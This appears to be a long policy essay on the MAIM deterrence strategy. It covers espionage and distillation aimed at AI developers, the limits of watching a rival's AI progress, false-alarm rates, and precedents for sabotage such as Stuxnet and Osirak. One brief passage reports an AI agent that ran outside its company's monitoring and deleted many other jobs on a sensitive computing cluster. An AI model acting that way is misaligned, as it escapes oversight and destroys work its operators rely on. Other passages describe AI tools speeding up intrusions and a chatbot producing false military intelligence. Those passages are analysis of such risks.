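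In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for its openness but was unhappy with its level of protection. He pointed out that Anthropic's report also disclosed an unreleased model, whose theft he thought would be extremely bad. Anthropic had improved its models since February without promising protection against any new class of attacker.

An attacker who is out of scope could still fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious operation by a state has a 10% chance of reaching a developer's weights. Ten such operations would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can mount many times that number every year, so ten against the world's most valuable AI companies is not a lot. Real attempts are not independent, and a failed one may lead the developer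 to improve its defences. But the developer still has to stop every attempt by a state that can take its time.

### Known incidents

The public list of successful foreign operations against AI developers is short, and few of the entries involve a state. If the assessments are right, one might expect a long list.

| Date | Target | Suspected or known actor | What the actor reached | Confidence in attribution |
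|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | Linwei Ding, an engineer | Confidential files on AI chips and supercomputers | High: a jury convicted him |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | An unidentified hacker | Internal messages about its technology | Low: OpenAI suspected a private individual |
| 2023–24 | Microsoft | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Senior leaders' emails and some source code | High |
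| November 2025 | A supplier to OpenAI | Unidentified | Contact and usage data of some customers | Low |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, through its vendors | A few contractors | Use of an unreleased model | High for the contractors, with no state named |
| 2026 | Anthropic and other American developers | Chinese AI companies | Very large numbers of model answers | Fairly high for the companies, lower for the state |
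| September 2026 | OpenAI | Three security researchers | An internal code repository | Certain: they reported it themselves |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | An engineer at the company | Allegedly, conversations in a conference room | Unproven: an accusation after an arrest |

The breach of Microsoft is the clearest success by a foreign government. In January 2024 the company disclosed that Russian state hackers had been reading some of its senior leaders' emails since the previous November, and it later added that they had accessed some source code. Microsoft trains AI models and was then OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, but the breach is not evidence that Russia was after AI. Microsoft believed the hackers were initially looking for what the company knew about them. The breach does show that a state could get into a large technology company with a big security staff.

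OpenAI's 2023 breach is closer to the kind of spying that MAIM depends on. An intruder got into the company's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The press reported the breach about 15 months later. If the executives were right, someone without a state's resources got some of the information that a worried government would most want.

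Ding's case shows what an insider can take. As a software engineer at Google, he copied thousands of pages of confidential material over about a year while building ties to two technology companies in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files described the chips, machines and software that Google uses to run large AI workloads, but did not include a finished model.

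Ding's conviction for economic espionage does not establish that the Chinese government directed the theft. American law requires prosecutors to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. That is consistent with a state that rewards people who bring home useful knowledge, which may work as well as directing spies and is much harder to trace. Theft can also benefit domestic rivals. In 2025 the American developer xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking its secrets to OpenAI.

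Attackers can also reach AI developers through their suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that someone had broken into a company that analysed how people used its website for developers. The intruder took names, email addresses and similar data about some customers, but no model weights or conversations. Such data has limited value in itself, but it could help a spy choose whom to approach.

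The incident at Anthropic's vendors was more serious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies gained access to models outside their assigned work. They could use one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, although Anthropic had judged it too dangerous for public release. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out from an outside tip. Nobody took the weights or entered the company's core networks.

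Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that the contractors used the model to develop biological weapons. He mainly worries that someone could have used the access to distill the model. That possibility makes the incident important even without a known link to a foreign government. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to study an unreleased American model could have recruited a contractor instead of defeating the company's best defences.

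Other cases involve people who work at or around the developers. In July 2026, someone sent AI policy experts phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away access or information. Those experts don't hold model weights, but they may know what governments and companies are planning. If the bugging accusation at OpenAI that October is true, someone thought researchers' conversations were worth risking prison to hear. But an accusation against one employee is far from proof of a foreign operation.

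### Distillation

Distillation is by far the largest part of the record by volume. The American agencies' September 2026 advisory is the most official statement on it. Anthropic's accusations have grown since its first report, and CyberScoop reports that the company has accused seven China-based labs since February, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu.

Copying a model by querying it is easier to attribute than most intrusions, because the developer can see every question the copier asks, along with payment details and patterns of use across thousands of accounts. However, this evidence comes from the developer making the accusation. Identifying the copier also doesn't establish that the Chinese government directed any of the copying, rather than merely knowing about it.

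What counts as an "attack" also depends partly on the developer's rules. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's definition, which covers getting around controls, such as regional restrictions, for the systematic, unauthorised collection of a model's output to train another model. Anthropic does not sell its models in China, so a Chinese company has to get around a control to use them. But the scale makes an innocent explanation unlikely. Anthropic counts an attack as successful only if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and makes the copier's model noticeably better at risky skills. Even if every transcript contained a hundred exchanges, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation would come to 160,000 transcripts, well above that threshold.

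Distillation is poor evidence that developers are open to espionage, because it relies on ordinary access to their models. But it does show that several Chinese companies wanted American capabilities enough to run large, deceptive operations to get them. That demand would remain if developers blocked distillation, which supports Anthropic's point about theft.

### Spying on Chinese developers

Little is public about American spying on Chinese AI developers, but American intelligence agencies have targeted Chinese technology companies before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the NSA had entered the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and obtained information about its products and executives. Huawei now makes some of China's most important AI chips. The NSA is very likely still interested in Huawei, and very likely interested in the AI developer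 DeepSeek as well.

The known incidents at DeepSeek are much weaker evidence. When its R1 model became famous in January 2025, the company limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. A Chinese security firm traced much of the traffic to addresses in the United States. But attackers can use computers in any country, and flooding a service with traffic is disruption rather than spying. That same month, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had made a basic security mistake by leaving a database containing users' chats open to the internet. DeepSeek closed it after they reported it.

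The Chinese government seems to think that its AI developers are targets for foreign spies. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. This advice suggests that officials are worried, but they may be overestimating the risk.

The difference between the two public records probably reflects differences in disclosure more than differences in spying. American companies face disclosure rules, lawsuits and press scrutiny. Chinese companies have fewer reasons to disclose NSA intrusions, and the NSA has no reason to. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the United States sees Chinese projects as clearly as China may see American ones. This matters because MAIM depends on each side being able to monitor the other.

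### What AI changes for attackers

On the same day as the *Financial Times* report, *The New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool to breach several American government agencies. American officials said the breaches reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. *The Jerusalem Post* adds that the tool can automate attacks and let hackers move quickly between targets. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China has denied such accusations in the past.

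If the report is accurate, it suggests that AI developers are exposed too. Intelligence agencies have used vetted staff and isolated networks to guard secrets from foreign states for decades, while OpenAI and Anthropic are still recruiting people to do this. But the comparison is limited because a large agency has many old systems to defend, and "sensitive networks" may cover anything from personnel records to the names of agents. Breaking into one part of the FBI may be easier than copying the weights of a model that few employees can access.

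There is less doubt that AI reduces the work that hacking takes. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company thinks discussion of AI and hacking focuses too much on finding software flaws. It is more worried that AI speeds up every stage of an operation and lets attackers cover more targets with fewer people. In one case that CyberScoop describes, an intrusion through a shared supplier exposed more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Attackers linked to a criminal group were responsible, and a state could presumably do the same.

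That September, security researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to help them breach OpenAI in less than 72 hours. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) identifies them as three people from Hacktron, a small firm in India. They reached an internal code repository and then reported the problem to OpenAI, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

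Three people worked for three days, or about nine person-days, so this was at most an SL2 operation on RAND's scale. It succeeded against a company that the December ratings put at about SL3. The two findings are compatible because the ratings are for model weights, and the researchers reached code, which is harder to protect. But the incident also raises a problem for the scale, because RAND defined attackers by their numbers, time and money, and AI is changing how much a given number of people can do. A developer's SL3 defences may now stop only SL2 attackers unless it improves them.

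### Is one software flaw enough?

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that a single zero-day would be enough to spy on most AI companies. This claim has several parts, and the evidence for them differs.

One flaw may well be enough to let an intruder read a company's internal messages. In 2023, an intruder at OpenAI learned about the company's technology from a single messaging system, so someone who can read such a system may not need to break into others.

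Attackers usually need more than one step to reach more valuable assets. Jungco (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* that the Hacktron researchers had to combine two weaknesses. This counts against the literal claim that one weakness is enough, but it supports the claim's broader point, since they found and combined the two in less than three days. Anthropic also mentions "chains" of zero-days when describing the state attackers it can't promise to stop, which suggests that it expects a single flaw not to be enough against its best-protected systems.

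No one is publicly known to have stolen a leading developer's weights. The contractors who used Mythos Preview never had a copy of its weights. Weights are harder to steal unnoticed than documents, because those of a leading model take up terabytes and few people have a legitimate reason to move them. A year's worth of important memos would take up a tiny fraction of that space.

It is harder to test whether the claim holds for most developers. Many companies use the same few products for email, chat and documents, and the supplier case, with its 40 corporate customers, shows that one intrusion can spread widely. But nobody has publicly shown an intrusion spreading to several frontier developers at once. Developers differ in which products they use and how they configure them, so a flaw that gave an intruder access to one company might be of little use at another.

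A government relying on MAIM needs to watch a project for years, but a flaw is useful only until someone finds and fixes it. If each flaw gave six months of access on average, a spy service would need about two a year to keep continuous access to one product, and more if its targets used different products. That seems well within the means of a leading cyber power. CyberScoop mentions one AI-assisted operation that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. AI also helps defenders, and nobody knows yet which side will gain more. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

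The claim is therefore roughly right if it means that states can monitor American developers for a while, but it goes beyond the evidence if it means that they can steal models or monitor every developer indefinitely. MAIM depends mostly on monitoring. It is harder to judge how much a government could learn about a rival's progress this way than whether it could gain access to the developers' systems.

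### Why successful spying may stay hidden

Most of the known cases involve insiders, copying through public access, or intruders with no known link to a state. Foreign intelligence services may have tried less hard, or failed more often, than the assessments imply, or their best operations may not appear in the record.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no foreign state has succeeded in breaking into an AI developer. Suppose a developer notices 30% of successful intrusions by a foreign state, and 30% of those it notices become public. Each intrusion then has a 9% chance of becoming public, and there is a 39% chance that none of ten would (0.91¹⁰). Someone who thought it equally likely that there had been ten successful intrusions or none, and then saw no public case, should lower the chance of ten from 50% to about 28%, which is still far too high to rule them out. These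 percentages are invented, and the lack of public cases would be more reassuring if companies notice and disclose most intrusions.

There are reasons to doubt that AI developers notice most intrusions. Anthropic's August report describes an error that left safety filters switched off for its human-feedback vendors from May 2025 until April 2026. The error involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and ai.rud.is explains that it also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have caught. In another case, an AI agent working outside the company's monitoring was discovered only because it deleted a large number of other jobs on a sensitive computer cluster. Neither incident was espionage, but a spy who only read files would give the company less reason to look.

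Disclosure is also patchy. In January 2010 Google announced that an attack originating in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and that at least 20 other large companies had been targets. Most of the others said nothing publicly. A company that discovers a foreign spy today may keep quiet for fear of losing customers, investors or its next government contract. Its government may also prefer silence, to watch the intruder or to avoid revealing how it detected the operation. According to the Jerusalem Post, the security firm CrowdStrike called China-affiliated hackers the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year. Security firms see many intrusions that the public never hears about, but they also sell protection from them.

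A capable state could probably read much of what goes on inside a leading American AI developer if it made this a priority, and at least one probably has. Whether any state has copied a frontier model's weights is much less certain, because weights are better defended and no such theft is publicly known. Gaps in the evidence should not be treated as proof of what one already believes. Former officials who want tighter security, companies that want government help and strategists who want a standoff all have some reason to describe American AI as completely exposed.

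Governments know more than the public about how exposed AI developers are. China's Ministry of State Security knows whether it has people or software inside OpenAI, and the NSA may know too. Deterrence depends on what those governments believe, so nobody outside the two intelligence services can tell whether the standoff that MAIM describes is already partly in place or lacks the access it requires.

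## What could spying reveal about a rival's progress?

A spy inside an AI developer could probably find out when the next training run starts. The spy's government wants to know how close the developer is to a system that would change the balance of power, which is harder to find out. Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which somebody knows and a spy could steal, from mysteries, which nobody can answer yet. The date of a training run is a secret, but whether the new model will be able to do AI research without human help is partly a mystery, even to the people training it. A foreign government with excellent access will therefore rarely know much more than the developer's own staff.

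### Arnold's argument that progress is hard to observe

In an August 2025 AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM exposes governments to two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In a false negative, they might miss a powerful new model design and let China reach superintelligence first.

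Governments may be tracking the wrong signs of a rival's progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasises computing power, chips and data centres, which are fairly easy to count. Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data could matter just as much, and these are much harder to see from outside.

A developer might also make a sudden breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before its rivals understood what had happened. A government that suspects this can wait for better information or attack at once. If it believes that waiting could mean permanent subordination, it may attack on weak evidence. Its rival may anticipate this and attack first.

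The third difficulty is the number of projects. Arnold counts at least a dozen American organisations developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. That count probably overstates the problem, because only a few of them have enough chips for large-scale, fully automated research. But a government would still have to watch several companies, and a breakthrough could come from one it had neglected.

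Finally, spying gives the other side reasons to hide and mislead. A government that fears sabotage might spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is. American developers, by contrast, often have an incentive to exaggerate their progress to impress investors and customers. A foreign analyst reading a company's internal forecasts would have to decide whether its staff believed them.

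Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce the danger. They add that where other communication has failed, a state can use early, mild interventions to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line.

They are right about where the uncertainty comes from, but a policy of sabotage makes errors more dangerous. A government that misjudges its rival by a year may waste a lot of money if it is only racing, but if it is committed to sabotage, the same error may lead it to attack a harmless project or fail to stop a dangerous one. Whether MAIM adds to the danger depends on what states would do without it. If they would sabotage each other anyway, agreed steps and better information would help, but if most of them would just keep racing, the policy would create a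 danger that the race alone did not. In either case, a lot depends on how much a government can see of its rival's progress.

### Buildings and electricity

Large data centres are the easiest part of a frontier project to watch. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of them. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news reports and satellite pictures, then estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost using models based on commercial imagery, building permits and company disclosures. Cooling equipment is a useful clue to power use, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not detail how to analyse the pictures, which makes its estimates harder for others to reproduce.

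Public coverage of AI data centers is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By July 2026 the hub covered more than 60 sites, finished or under construction. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) puts their share at roughly 27%. Only three of the sites were in China. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and presumably know about many more.

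This kind of evidence can calm fears as well as raise them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that the site has at most 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Satellite pictures also show that builders have demolished villages to make room for the site. Without the estimates, a nervous American official might take that as a sign of a huge national effort.

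A good estimate for one site does not give a good estimate for a whole country. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published figures for China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Counting data centres of every kind, they find more than 1,000 facilities in China with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells such data and benefits if other estimates look unreliable. But such a wide range is plausible, because several of the largest Chinese data-centre landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange and most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

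Even good measurements of a data center reveal little about the work done inside it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has computing power equal to 199,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it names the types of Google chip used there. But it marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Electricity use is also a poor guide to growth in computing power. Epoch expects the site's electrical power to rise by about two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its computing power rises about four and a half times. A foreign analyst who tracked the electricity but missed the new chips would badly underestimate the growth in computing power.

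### Chip purchases and the surprise of DeepSeek

Governments can estimate a rival's chip purchases from customs records, manufacturers' accounts and informants. These estimates are less certain than counts of buildings, since companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad. They are still valuable, because the number of chips limits the size of a developer's training runs and how many automated researchers it can operate.

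Better methods make that limit less certain. On the trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a developer whose methods are a year ahead can match a rival with about three times as many chips. Much larger gaps are more informative. The Horinger site would need about 14 times its present computing power to equal Colossus 2. On the same trend, making up that difference through better methods alone would require a lead of about two and a half years. Counting chips can therefore rule out some fears, but it can't establish which of two similar developers is ahead.

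DeepSeek is the usual example of how counting hardware can mislead. Its R1 model shocked technology companies and financial markets in January 2025. AI Frontiers cites a report that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as were many leading American developers. Arnold takes this as evidence that algorithms deserve as much attention as hardware.

The DeepSeek case is weaker evidence that the company's progress was hidden. DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and published a long technical description of V3 that December. Many officials and investors seem to have overlooked or underrated this public information, a problem that better spying would not have fixed. Some then overreacted, mistaking the cost of V3's final training run for the cost of the whole project. Observers could easily misjudge a company that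 keeps its methods secret, since they misjudged one that published them.

### What only insiders know

Staff and their plans are the best source on what a developer uses its chips for, which satellites cannot show. Internal messages could show how much computing power the developer gives to automated research and how often people still have to step in. A government worried about fully automated research would find this more useful than satellite images. But managers change their plans, and colleagues disagree about how well a project is going, so a spy's impression may depend heavily on whose messages the spy reads.

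A spy can more easily steal some of a developer's algorithmic insights than understand them as a whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that these insights are spread across people and documents, so a spy has a fair chance of learning some of them. But a spy who has learned five important techniques cannot tell whether a sixth is missing. The value of a technique may also become clear only when the developer combines it with others in a large training run.

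Compartmentalisation would make it harder to assess a rival's progress, because a recruited employee would not know how close the whole project was to succeeding. The government that recruited them might then receive accurate information regularly and still be unable to judge the danger.

The abilities of unreleased models are the hardest to discover. Spies could steal test results, or someone with access could try the model directly, as the contractors who reached Mythos Preview did. Copied weights would allow much more thorough testing, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind the model. But none of this would show for certain what the next model will do. Tests can also miss abilities that appear only when users give a model better tools or more computing power. The danger from automated research also depends on how the organisation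 uses the model, since the same AI is much less dangerous if people check each step than if it works unsupervised on 100,000 chips.

The United States and China probably lack different information about each other's progress. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China because American companies have had poor security and work in an open society. Leading Chinese developers are harder to infiltrate, and the state can require their help, but many of them release their models' weights. American researchers can therefore study finished Chinese models closely, but they know less about unfinished ones. China may know more about American plans, although it cannot download the leading American models to test them in the same way.

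### How often an alarm would be false

Even accurate spying can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 5% of the projects a government suspects are really dangerous. Its spies correctly flag 90% of the dangerous ones, but they also flag 10% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 imagined cases, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
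| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged projects are dangerous, or about 32%. Most of the alarms come from harmless projects because there are so many more of them. A president who heard that the agency catches nine in ten dangerous projects might wrongly assume that a flagged project was 90% likely to be dangerous, which is nearly three times the actual probability.

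A government that sabotaged every flagged project would hit a harmless one about two times in three. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm that sabotage prevents when the project is dangerous, and M the harm it does when the project is harmless. If we ignore the chance that sabotage fails, it is worthwhile on average only if

0.32 × H > 0.68 × M

so H has to be more than about twice M. A brief, covert disruption might pass this test, because a mistake would cost little. A missile strike on a nuclear power might not, because a mistake could start a nuclear war. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to begin with mild measures. It also shows the limits of that advice. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it will set H so high that even a 32% chance seems to justify almost anything.

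A second, independent source would help. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, a project that both flag has an 81% chance of being dangerous. But two sources may rely on the same planted document or share the same mistaken assumption, in which case the second adds very little. If the rival hides its work so well that spies miss half of the dangerous projects, a project flagged by one source has about a 21% chance of being dangerous.

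Watching many developers adds to the problem. If a government assessed a dozen harmless developers once a year, with a 10% chance of a false alarm for each, it would have about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year. This assumes that the errors are independent, but it roughly illustrates the risk that a government under pressure to act could face when watching Arnold's dozen projects.

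The most important number is probably the 5% of suspected projects assumed to be dangerous. If it were 30%, the same spying would be right about 79% of the time. The share of dangerous projects may well grow as developers automate more of their research. But nobody has a record of past bids for superintelligence from which to calculate that share, or to check how often spies would recognise such a bid. Two analysts could therefore read the same stolen documents and reach opposite conclusions because they started with different expectations.

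### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military had prepared to act on it.

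According to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's reporting, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write this up in the military's usual format, which seems to have made the claim look more reliable. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found the error.

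CNN relied on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about what China would have done.

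The case matters for MAIM because the Americans had secret intelligence about the ship and still misread it. A ship's cargo is also much easier to check than a rival's progress in AI, since a boarding party can open the containers. And the officials had time to check while the operation was getting under way. A government that feared an imminent breakthrough might spend less time checking, and might show the evidence to only a few people to protect its source inside the rival's company.

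Greater use of AI in intelligence work could make such mistakes more common. Defense One (2026) describes research from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school that found people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. But AI could also help analysts notice contradictions by comparing far more documents than they could read themselves. Which effect is larger will depend on whether someone still goes back to the original evidence. Schuler reports that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

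People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, China allowed inspectors to search the ship in a Saudi port with American advisers present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals.

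## How much delay could sabotage cause?

No known incident at an AI developer involved a state sabotaging a frontier project by cyber means. The people behind these incidents took documents, copied answers or used models they should not have had. The flood of traffic that DeepSeek reported in January 2025 did disrupt a public service, but it did not hit a training run, and nobody has shown that a government was responsible.

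Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilising AI project, but there is no known case of it. They could still be right, because governments may not yet have had a strong enough reason to try, and a developer could mistake successful covert sabotage for an ordinary fault. Without a known case, any estimate of the delay has to come from attacks on other targets. The best-studied are the attacks on an Iranian enrichment plant and an Iraqi reactor, and since March 2026 there have also been attacks on commercial data centres.

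### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which became publicly known in 2010, was malicious software that damaged machines at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel. The American government feared that enrichment would lead to a nuclear weapon, and Israel was pressing for an attack on the plant. President George W. Bush disliked the options of supporting an Israeli attack or relying on negotiations, and reportedly asked his staff for a third. The operation, which took years to plan, was therefore meant to slow Iran down without a war.

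*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, in late 2009 or early 2010. The researchers inferred that the centrifuges had broken. This type broke often, but not usually in such numbers. A follow-up by the same researchers, described in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), put the loss at about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges. It called the effect significant but noted that Iran had kept accumulating enriched uranium.

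Estimates of the time lost vary widely. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put the setback at 18 months to two years. The officials had better information than outsiders, but they were judging their own government's operation. The broken machines alone can't explain a delay that long. If all 9,000 centrifuges had been working equally well, and 1,000 of them had stood idle for six months, Iran would have lost about 20 days of production. Most of an 18-month delay would have to come from Iran postponing expansion while its engineers looked for the cause. This is possible, since Aanonsen reports that the plant's managers blamed human error.

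Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, was much less impressed, concluding in a 2013 study that Stuxnet produced "at best" a "temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that quotes his conclusion, adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms.

Barzashka (2013) went further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, where she called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thought Stuxnet might even have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* gives two of her reasons: the attack taught Iran to protect its facilities better, and it persuaded the rest of the world that the programme had suffered a major setback, so Iran could carry on with less attention.

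The growth of the stockpile is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stockpile would have grown greatly even if the attack had halted production for six months. Iran added an average of about 1,500 kilograms a year over those five years, so a complete six-month halt would have reduced the stockpile by some 740 kilograms, or 9% of what Iran had in 2013. Measuring the delay would require knowing how much Iran would have produced without the attack, which nobody can observe. A slowdown of some months seems more likely than either two years or nothing, but the public figures aren't enough to confirm this.

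A delay of some months would matter more in AI than it did in Iran. Iran had been working on enrichment for many years, while Hendrycks and Khoja worry about a period of automated research that might last only months. A government worried about such a period might value even a short delay.

It would also have much less time to prepare. Aanonsen describes the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so that improving one tends to weaken the others. He concludes that they are usually too slow, too mild or too unreliable to be of much strategic use. A government trying to stop a bid for superintelligence would want all three, because it would have to act quickly and do serious damage, and would not want that damage to spread to hospitals or banks. The scholar Jason Healey replies that cyber operations look weak partly because states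 have not been willing to "play for higher stakes". He adds that they can affect many systems at once and that repeated operations can add up. Fear of a rival's superintelligence would raise the stakes, but it would not by itself shorten the preparation, so a government would probably have to start long before it knew whether it would need the operation.

Lindsay's wider argument is another reason not to generalize too easily from Stuxnet. He thinks cyber weapons slightly strengthen powerful states against weaker ones, because sophisticated attacks are so complicated to build. Stuxnet pitted two of the world's most capable cyber powers against a country under sanctions, while the United States and China are much more evenly matched. On the other hand, Natanz was a guarded state facility, whereas AI developers are companies that have only recently begun to hire counterintelligence staff. AI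 also now does some of the work that made such attacks expensive.

### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up, because Israel feared it would produce material for nuclear weapons. In *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?*, a 2017 chapter on cyberattacks and older kinds of preventive force, Arquilla thinks the raid clearly set back Saddam Hussein's plans. It did not end his ambitions, but the secret programme that followed moved slowly, and Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait.

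The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a more mixed verdict in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which drew on new primary sources. She found that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid and that the raid prompted it to start one. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but after a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

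Despite their differences, these accounts agree that the raid denied Iraq the reactor and forced it onto a slower route, but also made its government more determined. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb overall depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests that the reactor would have been less of a threat than Israel feared.

Something similar could happen in AI. An American developer is a company with shareholders and a limited budget. If a foreign attack wrecked one of its data centres, the government might decide that AI was too important to leave to companies, and pay for a larger and more secret project. The attack would have delayed one project but sped up its successor. Arquilla finds this pattern in naval history too. In 1801 the British navy attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen to keep it out of the hands of Britain's enemies.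 By 1807 the Danes had rebuilt and improved their fleet, and Britain had to send more than 50 ships and 25,000 soldiers to attack it again. Germany later feared a similar attack, and Arquilla thinks this fear made it build warships faster.

The Osirak raid and Stuxnet also suggest that a delay is most valuable when something else happens before it ends. In Iraq, that event was the 1991 war. Arquilla thinks Stuxnet may have discouraged Israel from bombing Iran and won some time for the nuclear agreement that followed. But the agreement did not last, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, including Natanz, from the air. A state that sabotaged a frontier project would need a use for the time, such as negotiating limits or catching up.

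### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. They belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing provider. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

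The outages affected banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Amazon divides each of its regions into separate zones so that customers can keep running if one zone fails, but the drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the standard recovery plans failed as a result, and customers had to rely on whatever copies they kept further away.

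Amazon first expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In September it gave up on some of the sites. Haranas (2026) writes in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline and that Amazon could not recover the data in one of the Emirati zones. But Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

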